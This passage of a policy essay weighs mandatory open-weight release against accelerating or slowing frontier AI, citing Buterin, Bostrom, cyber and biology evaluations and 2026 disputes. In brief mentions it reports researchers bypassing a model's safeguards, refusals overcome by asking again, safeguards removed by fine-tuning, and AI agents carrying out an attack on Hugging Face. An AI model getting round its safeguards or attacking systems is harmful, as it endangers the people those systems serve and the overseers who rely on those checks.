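Companies that earn their money elsewhere can afford to give models away. The investment firm High-Flyer owns DeepSeek. Nvidia and Amazon (the maker of Ergo) sell chips and computing power, so they can profit from a free model much as Bostrom's mining company profits from a method that anyone can copy.

Companies behind the frontier also lose less by publishing their models. In the invented example, the leader gives up $250 million a month by making its model public. A follower whose closed model would earn $80 million a month gives up $30 million a month by publishing it, and may gain users and a reputation. This helps explain why so many capable open models come from Chinese companies that are trying to catch up.

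In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open model, and two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed one. The open model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. It was also slightly behind o1, which OpenAI had released the previous December. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved the open release partly because the model was behind the frontier.

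Meta once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", because it did not want to depend on a rival's technology. Yet it delayed Behemoth, its largest open model, and cited new safety concerns as a reason for withholding its most capable systems. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety or money mattered more to Meta, because a frontier model has the least understood dangers and would also earn the most if kept closed. Meta can afford to release one because it still has advertising income, but that income does not guarantee a release. AI Frontiers similarly predicts that companies like Meta will share frontier models only temporarily, if at all.

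An open-source requirement would therefore do the most harm to companies that depend on selling access to models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A conglomerate could cover its losses with income from advertising, chips or cloud computing. If specialised laboratories cut their research budgets and conglomerates did not, a rule meant to reduce concentration of power could leave frontier development to a few of the largest technology companies. The Manhattan Institute's safe-harbour schedule would carry less of this risk, because it covers models that are behind the frontier, and developers earn less from exclusive control of those models.

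### A slower frontier with closer followers

A second invented example shows what followers might gain and lose. Suppose the frontier starts at 0 on a capability index and rises by 12 points a year, while open models stay 6 points behind. A release requirement immediately cuts the gap to 3 points, but it also lowers expected profits, which slows the frontier. The table shows the results after two years.

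| | Frontier | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Requirement, and the frontier rises by 11 points a year | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| Requirement, and the frontier rises by 9 points a year | 18 | 15 | 3 |

The requirement halves the gap between the leader and its followers in both cases. Followers have better models than they would have had without the requirement if the slowdown is mild, but worse models if it is severe.

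The slowdown matters more over time, because followers gain 3 points only once, while the frontier falls further below its old path every year. Followers are better off for the first three years if the frontier loses 1 point a year, but for only the first year if it loses 3. These figures illustrate Bostrom's point about small and large slowdowns. If shared research made every developer more productive, the frontier might not slow at all, and followers would keep their gain.

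People who, like Buterin, care mainly about concentration of power might accept the severe slowdown, since it still reduces the leader's advantage. Someone who hopes AI will help cure a disease would care more about the models' capabilities, and could reasonably prefer faster progress even if it left everyone else further behind the leader.

A legislature could start with a long delay before release and shorten it only if companies kept investing in new models, so it would not have to predict the size of the slowdown. Cuts to training budgets would be an early warning, because companies would make them before the slowdown appeared in their models' capabilities.

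## Misuse, and the alternative of trusted gatekeepers

Followers who catch up with the leading AI developers also gain their most dangerous capabilities. Some technologies do more harm the more people have them, because one reckless or malicious owner can hurt everyone else. Suppose that N people hold such a capability and that each has an independent chance, p, of causing a disaster with it in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is:

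1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person with access to a model has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year, the yearly risk that at least one of them does is 0.1% with 1,000 people and 63% with a million. These numbers are invented, and real people differ greatly in skill and motive. But even if almost everyone is trustworthy, the few exceptions can make wide access dangerous.

Developers also cannot reverse an open release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer that discovers a dangerous capability a month after publishing a model cannot recall the copies, monitor their use or ban the people who misuse them. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of Llama, but the Chinese military allegedly used the model anyway.

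A developer that releases models voluntarily can withhold one it considers too dangerous. A legal duty to publish would remove that choice unless the law made exceptions for safety, and then a gatekeeper would still have to decide which models qualified.

### Buterin's two rules

Buterin accepts that openness can be disastrous. He writes that giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but would almost certainly lead to billions of deaths. He also gives a milder example, in which nobody means any harm. If everyone can get plastic surgery, people may spend money and risk their health to look better than each other, and society may end up no better off. He places much of biotechnology somewhere between the two.

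Many people would respond by supporting a dangerous technology only if trustworthy gatekeepers controlled it, allowing good uses and blocking bad ones. The law could even require these gatekeepers to serve everyone who follows the rules. Buterin doubts that such gatekeepers exist. Many of the riskiest uses of technology are military, he argues, and armed forces have a poor record of restraining themselves. National governments usually control the gatekeepers, and no powerful body is responsible for ensuring equal access between countries. He adds that measures against abuse can become tools of power. In international finance, for example, a government that oversees a payment network can use it to punish other countries.

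He proposes two rules instead:

- If a technology creates so much danger of everyone harming everyone that you would accept it only under central gatekeepers, consider not building it at all, and invest in safer alternatives.
- If you oppose a technology because it could help some people dominate others, consider building it as open source, so that everyone has a fair chance to understand it and take part.

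Buterin asks people to consider these options but does not claim they are always right. The advice not to build is hard to follow when several developers are competing, because one developer's restraint does not stop the others. To stop them all, governments would need the power to inspect laboratories and punish violations, which is the kind of authority Buterin distrusts.

### Whether frontier models fall under his exceptions

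Buterin would not push forward weapons, superintelligent AI or gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly. He does not say where superintelligence begins. The word usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field, and today's frontier models do not appear to meet that standard.

AI models exceed most experts in some fields. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human security experts. A model with this ability can serve some of the purposes of a weapon, even if its developer built it to write software.

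If the exception for weapons covers such models, Buterin's case for openness does not apply to many of the systems that give their owners the most power. If it covers only products designed as weapons, his argument would support publishing Mythos 5. His support for Moonshot's decision to leave advanced offensive cyber skills out of Kimi 3.1 suggests a compromise in which developers publish capable models without their most dangerous abilities.

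That compromise depends on separating dangerous skills from useful ones, which is difficult in software. A programmer might ask a model to list the flaws in her code so that she can repair them, but an attacker could use the same list to break in. Developers can remove some specialised knowledge about attacks from a model, but if it is good at repairing software, it will probably remain useful to attackers.

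The exception for superintelligence also creates a problem before anyone builds such a system. Developers who publish the weights and training methods of each frontier model help many others build a more capable one. Someone who opposes building superintelligent AI therefore has a reason to oppose publishing the models that come just before it.

### Nuclear weapons, geoengineering and hacking

Buterin's rules work better for some technologies than for others, as three examples show.

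| Technology | Danger if many have it | Danger if few have it | What limits misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | More wars and accidents, or nuclear terrorism | Nuclear powers can coerce other countries | Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make |
| Geoengineering | Countries alter the climate against each other's wishes | One country decides for everyone | Other countries can detect it and respond |
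| AI models with strong hacking skills | Criminals attack hospitals, banks and power grids | A government or company spies on its opponents | Defenders can repair software, but this takes time |

Buterin would advise against building nuclear weapons, but once several countries had them, the remaining choice was between restricting them and letting them spread. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. Treaties and inspections are part of the reason, along with military alliances and the difficulty of making the materials. Restriction has worked better than Buterin's scepticism about gatekeepers would suggest, although it left a few countries able to threaten the rest.

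Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Buterin would want it developed openly, so that many countries could use it and people could judge for themselves whether it was safe and effective. He thinks countries could still restrict its use, because they could easily detect each other's large projects and enforce agreements against them.

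Nobody can monitor a hacking model in the same way, because a criminal can run a downloaded copy on a private server, and investigators may struggle to trace an attack to a person, let alone to a model. Published weights also give anyone with suitable servers a working system, whereas published research on nuclear physics does not supply the uranium.

Buterin's rules conflict for a model with strong cyber skills, because it creates both dangers they address. Wide access would help criminals, but it would also help hospitals find their own security weaknesses and would deny governments a monopoly on the best spying tools. The right choice depends on how much each group would gain, which cannot be determined from the rules.

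### How much risk open models add

Evidence about cyberattacks comes mainly from tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats the open models' lag of four to seven months as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to repair software before attackers can get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

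AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One simulation involved a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. Safeguards hardly affected the tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again.

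These results do not show how much crime open models have caused or will cause. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder. But AISI did not adapt the open models to improve their performance, which a determined attacker might do.

The lag could also be longer for the hardest skills. AISI warns that its findings cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that Kimi K3 failed all 41 of the most demanding tests involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models, tested without their outer safeguards, passed an average of 20.

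*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work similar to the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

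Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and tended to get further through the other procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a small disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

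The trial was too small to be conclusive. Experts had forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also received a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The results are weak evidence of how AI would help a trained biologist.

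The participants used closed models, but Hong and colleagues had the safety filters switched off, so the trial gives some idea of how much an open model of similar ability could help. Open models have since improved. On Epoch AI's general index, the open model Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model the participants used. The trial is therefore somewhat reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but much less so about the open models of late 2026.

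Practical skill seems to have been a large obstacle, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hacking has no comparable physical obstacle, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. Wide access may therefore become dangerous in cybersecurity sooner than in biology. Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe to date as evidence of safety.

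### The Soviet bioweapons programme

Buterin's main historical example of untrustworthy gatekeepers is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a large secret biological weapons programme that worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and tularemia. Buterin quotes an account of research by the journalist David Hoffman, who found several high-level resolutions about the programme from the mid-to-late 1980s. Even a 1990 memo to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, left out part of the truth. Buterin also cites a claim that other countries may have gained access to the programme after the Soviet Union collapsed.

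The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a government can break its own promises and that secrecy makes this easier. It is weaker evidence for openness, because if the Soviet scientists had published their methods, more people would have known about the programme but could also have copied it. Inspections would have been a better remedy, but the convention did not provide for any.

The example also counts against Buterin's advice to consider not building such things. Governments had agreed not to build biological weapons, and one built them anyway. A ban without inspections depends on trusting governments, just as controlled access does.

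### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US government issued an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way.

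The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company later tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the suspension did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has access to intelligence that the company may not have.

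On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

This supports Buterin's point that national gatekeepers do not treat countries equally. The order distinguished users by nationality, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. A British minister responded by raising technological sovereignty and pointing to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

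The government's motives were also open to suspicion. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nothing in the public record proves that this dispute influenced the June order. But when the government is both a frustrated customer and a gatekeeper, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting for safety reasons.

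Some users began looking for alternatives. Dawn quotes Haitham Mengad, who runs an AI music company, comparing the loss of Fable to losing a drug and calling the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, who heads Barndoor AI, said that a product built around one frontier model becomes much less reliable if the model can suddenly disappear, and that companies no longer buy from only one supplier. Interest grew in GLM-5.2, which customers could run on their own servers. These are individual reactions, and the closed leaders' share on OpenRouter began falling in January, so the order can explain only part of that fall.

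Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected to how the government had used its power. The dispute also ended within three weeks, whereas nobody can correct a mistaken decision to publish weights.

### What controlled access can do

Under controlled access, a company or government decides who may use a model and can later reverse that decision. Members of Project Glasswing, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, two months before Fable 5 reached the public. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that the group had grown to about 200 organisations and that the model had found thousands of software flaws. A staged release like this gives defenders a head start.

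The company can also respond when safeguards fail. Anthropic says it had trained a new filter within about two weeks of the June order, and that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company also keeps customers' data for 30 days to help detect and study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Neither measure would work on a copy of the model running on someone else's computer.

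Safeguards hinder honest users, because the new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Controlled access also leaves the company's employees with a more powerful tool than its customers have. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that this imbalance would become unsustainable if AI became very powerful. Rivals, spies and criminals would try to steal the weights, and ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies and agencies that controlled them. A licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

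Theft is a serious weakness of controlled access, but a thief usually has reasons not to share a stolen model with everyone. Howard's argument about power is stronger, because vetting users doesn't restrain whoever does the vetting.

Restrictions can also push people towards less supervised alternatives. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose access to leading models may turn to informal channels, foreign providers or smuggled chips. This matters most for countries without the computing power to train their own models. He expects fewer people to turn to these alternatives if governments offer affordable access through monitored cloud services. He also notes that researchers have removed safeguards from a closed model by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service, so keeping the weights private does not guarantee that safeguards stay in place. The developer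 can, however, monitor or close that service.

Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release each model according to its risks and the evidence that its safeguards work. Developers could publish many models while restricting those that pose a credible threat. This would give customers more independence than keeping every model closed. But evaluators would still have to decide which models were safe enough, and their standards could become stricter for political or commercial reasons.

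### The vulnerable world hypothesis and defensive acceleration

In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn mostly beneficial or mixed technologies. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, so that a few people who wanted mass destruction would be enough to devastate it.

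Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause a disaster. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, highly effective policing and global governance might be necessary, and he recognises that both could enable tyranny.

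If someone developed a technology that would destroy civilization by default, an open-source requirement would be dangerous because it would spread that technology soon afterward. But the policing that Bostrom considers to prevent such destruction would concentrate power more than a closed AI industry does.

In 2023 Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, to reduce this conflict. The "d" stands mainly for defence and decentralisation. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them. Better ventilation and air filters can slow the spread of any airborne disease, natural or engineered. Programmers can use mathematical proofs to rule out certain flaws in software. These protections don't require anyone to identify the attacker first.

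In the example at the start of this section, a million holders produced a 63% yearly risk of disaster. If defences stopped 99% of the attempts, the risk would fall to about 1%. People could then have much wider access to the technology without a gatekeeper.

Defences have to be ready in time, however. By AISI's estimate, software defenders have four to seven months, and many organisations take longer than that to update old equipment. Improving the ventilation in a country's buildings could take many years. A legislature could make the release of a dangerous capability depend on the main protections being in place, instead of setting a fixed delay. Someone would still have to judge whether those protections were good enough.

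### How a disaster could centralise control

An open model could also concentrate power by causing a disaster. Suppose criminals used one to shut down hospitals across a country. The developer could not withdraw the model, so the government would have to act against what it could still control, such as websites that share models, data centres and chips. If the model ran on ordinary computers, officials might want to monitor those too. Howard quotes a researcher who concluded that fully enforcing AI rules through hardware would mean policing how individuals use their own computers. Howard uses this to argue against licensing AI models, but a disaster with an open model could create demand for such policing.

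Governments often expand their powers after an attack. The United States widened its surveillance powers by passing the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models, though there had been no known attack. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by Dawn, expects that if governments considered models as capable as Mythos dangerous, China would not want them to be open either.

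This argument also applies to closed models. OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and a disaster caused by a closed model could lead to emergency powers. Keeping models closed may also leave fewer people able to build defences. But after a disaster with a closed model, a government could start by ordering one company to switch it off, while stopping the use of an open model would require controlling many more people.

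People who want openness to last therefore have their own reason to keep a few highly dangerous capabilities out of open models. A narrow exemption, agreed in advance and subject to court review, would give gatekeepers some power, but probably less than emergency laws passed after a disaster would.

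## Open-source requirements compared with acceleration and slowdown

A legislature that fears concentration of power could require open-source release, speed up AI development so that more companies compete, or slow it down so that courts, regulators and voters have time to respond. Each policy has supporters who claim it would prevent such concentration.

### Three policies and their cases on power

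A government that wants faster progress can remove legal limits on AI and subsidise data centres, electricity and computing time. Hardly anyone proposes removing every limit. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, proposed a moderate version of this approach in *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional in October 2025. His bill would stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years and leave most harms to the courts. But it would also require the largest developers to disclose how they test for and reduce risks.

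Supporters of acceleration argue that competition prevents monopoly and that regulation hinders competition. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion, but 20% for a start-up that earns $100 million. With fewer rules, more start-ups survive and customers have more choice.

This argument works better for AI products than for frontier models, because the cost of training a frontier model keeps out far more rivals than a $20 million rule does. Data centre subsidies also go mainly to companies that can afford to build data centres. If scale favours the leading company, faster growth widens its lead unless knowledge also spreads faster.

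Slowing down means limiting how quickly companies train or use more capable models, for example with a cap on computing power, a compulsory waiting period or a complete pause. Its supporters say that institutions need time to catch up with developers. A legislature may take two years to pass a law, by which time companies have replaced the models that prompted it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei describing AI companies as a source of risk, since they control large data centres and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that society needs time to deliberate on how people use the technology. But the extra time helps only if institutions use it well, and companies can spend it lobbying.

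A release requirement lets companies train models as fast as they like but makes them publish those models. Buterin and others who favour openness think how people build a technology matters more than how fast they build it. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that scientists can now reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. But he rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with its own large supply of computing power.

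Amodei also thinks that how companies build AI matters a great deal, but he means safeguards and careful training. People can therefore agree that how companies build AI matters more than how fast they build it and still disagree about publishing weights.

### What the letters and statements of 2026 asked for

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a much lower cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3's release prompted American companies to defend open weights. On 24 July, 35 of them published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which many others later signed.

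The companies argued that competition from open models spreads the gains of AI, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They did not ask it to require anyone to release a model, so OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed.

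Four days later, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text and reports 1,224 signatories. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, not that a slowdown begin immediately.

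Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic. By one count, about 10% of its staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies could simply stop (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). The signatories' point about competition partly answers this objection, because a company that stops alone may just lose its place to a less careful one.

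The two July letters are compatible, because a person can want both more open models behind the frontier and a way to slow development at the frontier. OpenAI signed the first letter and endorsed the second, and Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter despite his earlier proposal to restrain state regulation.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

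- Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

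On the day the essay appeared, the software engineer Jake Gold published *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), which calls for a law requiring any model that a company offers to the public to have open weights from the first day. He wants this law because it would slow the leaders down, so he regards the burden on developers as an advantage.

Gold also claims that companies could not get around his law. But he exempts internal models, so a company could keep its best model for its own use, as OpenAI did with the model that wrote its mathematics manuscripts.

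Three days later, the Open Source Initiative joined the Carnegie Mellon-led Open Forum for AI in asking for more investment and collaboration to develop American open models. The Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) argues that such models promote competition through local control and lower costs. Like the companies in July, the Initiative asks for support rather than a requirement to publish.

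### Amodei's proposals since October

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed five principles for a law to slow development. The most concrete would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic says it is trying a 14-day version and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

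The delay might be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up research, but the explanation for the small effect is plausible.

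Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to defend pacing from an accelerationist position.

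A law may have a better chance after Democrats take over Congress in January, though Trump could still veto it. *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, connects the takeover with the timing of Amodei's essay.

### Whether regulation protects the companies that ask for it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, and many critics see it in the laboratories' proposals. Gold expects the leading companies to help write any rules because few others understand the technical details. Each incident would then add another rule that large companies could afford to follow but their challengers could not.

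OpenAI's proposals for mandatory testing and incident reporting drew the same complaint. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) points out that well-resourced laboratories already do everything OpenAI proposes, while a smaller company might need a new department to comply.

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. But *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (The American Conservative, 2026) reports that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

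Amodei replied on X that regulation can also restrain powerful companies. He compared fair institutions to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He wrote that Anthropic's proposals exempt small developers and that his preferred way of pacing development would slow only the very best models, leaving challengers, including open-weight developers, free to catch up. He also argued that open weights mostly shift power towards whoever owns the most chips.

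The framework that Anthropic published in June has substantial exemptions. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). In the example of the $20 million rule, the start-up would pay nothing, but a challenger that had just reached $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of it, a far larger share than the leader would pay. Amodei's reply therefore works well for small companies but less well for the mid-sized ones most likely to threaten the leaders.

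Exempting small companies also leaves open who chooses the evaluators and what happens when they find a problem. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who work at a company's invitation have no such penalties to back them up.

Outsiders cannot easily check voluntary restraint either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run. The company did disclose a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A delay therefore probably occurred, but the disclosure reveals little about whether the company gave up much.

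Amodei's November principles address some of these complaints. They would require testing by public agencies or licensed third parties and let authorities block training or internal use as well as sale. In October, critics had attacked Anthropic's leaked draft bill for overriding parts of state law, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

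Asking who pays for compliance with a rule and who appoints the evaluators is more useful than asking why companies support it. Nobody can prove a company's motives, and a rule can protect incumbents even if its supporters are sincere. Supporters of open models also have commercial interests, since Nvidia and Microsoft earn money when more people run these models.

### How the three policies compare

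In the table, acceleration means subsidies with no new limits, and slowdown means a legal waiting period or cap on frontier training. The release requirement means developers must publish a model's weights and training code after a fixed delay.

| | Acceleration | Slowdown | Release requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic power | More competition in products, but subsidies favour companies with data centres | Followers gain if the rule binds only the leaders | Lower prices and more suppliers, but owners of chips and customers keep their advantage |
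| Political power | Companies gain influence as the state gives up controls | Regulators gain the power to stop companies | Governments find it harder to cut off published models, but officials judge compliance |
| Information asymmetry | Remains wide without disclosure rules | Narrows for regulators if evaluators get real access | Narrows for rivals and researchers, but incidents and internal models stay hidden |
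| Speed | Faster | Slower, by months or years depending on the rule | Followers speed up, and the frontier may slow down |
| Enforceability | Easy, since the government mostly spends money | Difficult, especially across borders | Moderate for models on sale, difficult for internal ones |
| Reversibility | Subsidies can end, but the leaders' gains remain | A government can lift the limit, but nobody can recover the lost time | A legislature can repeal the rule, but nobody can recall the models |

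None of the three policies is best at limiting every kind of power. A slowdown gives the state more control over companies, which will reassure only people who trust the state. A release requirement protects users from both companies and governments but doesn't change who controls the chips. Acceleration has the weakest case for reducing concentration of power, because it relies on competition in a market where the cost of entry keeps rising.

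Enforcement is the main weakness of a slowdown. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) compares Amodei's speed limit with arms control. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but left out underground tests, which they could not. A data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where a model is answering users' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside.

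### Slowing only the closed leaders

Suppose a pause binds the leading closed laboratories while open developers continue. If open models are L months behind and the leaders move at a fraction f of the open developers' speed, the open developers catch up after:

L / (1 − f) months

The table applies this to Epoch AI's average lag of four months and to a lag of nine months, the middle of the range the LessWrong analysis found on private benchmarks.

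| Leaders' speed compared with open developers' | Four-month lag | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 4 months | 9 months |
| Half | 8 months | 18 months |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 36 months |

These times are probably too short, because open developers learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open models, are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not distill American models, copy proven methods or use smuggled chips. During a pause they could keep learning from the models already available, but to overtake the leaders they would need more of their own discoveries and computing power. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink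 their lead but probably not eliminate it.

Slowing only the leaders would spread capability without forcing anyone to publish. It might help followers more than a release requirement that developers found ways to avoid. But once open models reached the level at which the leaders had paused, the government would have to extend the pause to open models or let the leaders resume. By then the leaders would have less time to take precautions without being overtaken, which is the danger that "Racing to the Precipice" describes.

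Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute call one version of this situation "Subversion" in a preprint described by the New Indian Express. The leader pauses and the follower sprints to take advantage. In their model, this stops when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chips are cut off. That would favour sharing evidence with China about accidents over relying on export controls, though a two-player model leaves out most of the companies involved.

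A government could also make companies test finished models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the leaders' true advantage, because rivals would have fewer new models to learn from. The companies' employees would also have access to better models than the public for longer, so this kind of slowdown could increase concentration of power.

As a remedy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that Amodei's waiting period begin only when the company makes the model available to the public (summarised in AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Patel reasons that using a model to build its successor is riskier than selling it, so a company that is not confident enough to sell a model should not use it to build another. Unlike Gold's law and other sale triggers, the rule would discourage companies from keeping their best models to themselves.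 It could also push a company to sell a dangerous model too early. Requiring companies to offer the model through a monitored service before releasing the weights would at least let them withdraw it.

### Slowing everyone

A pause that binds every developer would stop open developers from catching up, but it would conflict with a requirement to publish, because published methods can reduce the computing needed to train a model. Suppose countries agree to ban training runs above 10^26 operations, which rules out a model that needs 10^27. If someone published a method that cut the computing needed by a factor of 11, roughly the saving Epoch AI estimated between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, that model would need about 9 × 10^25 operations and fall below the limit.

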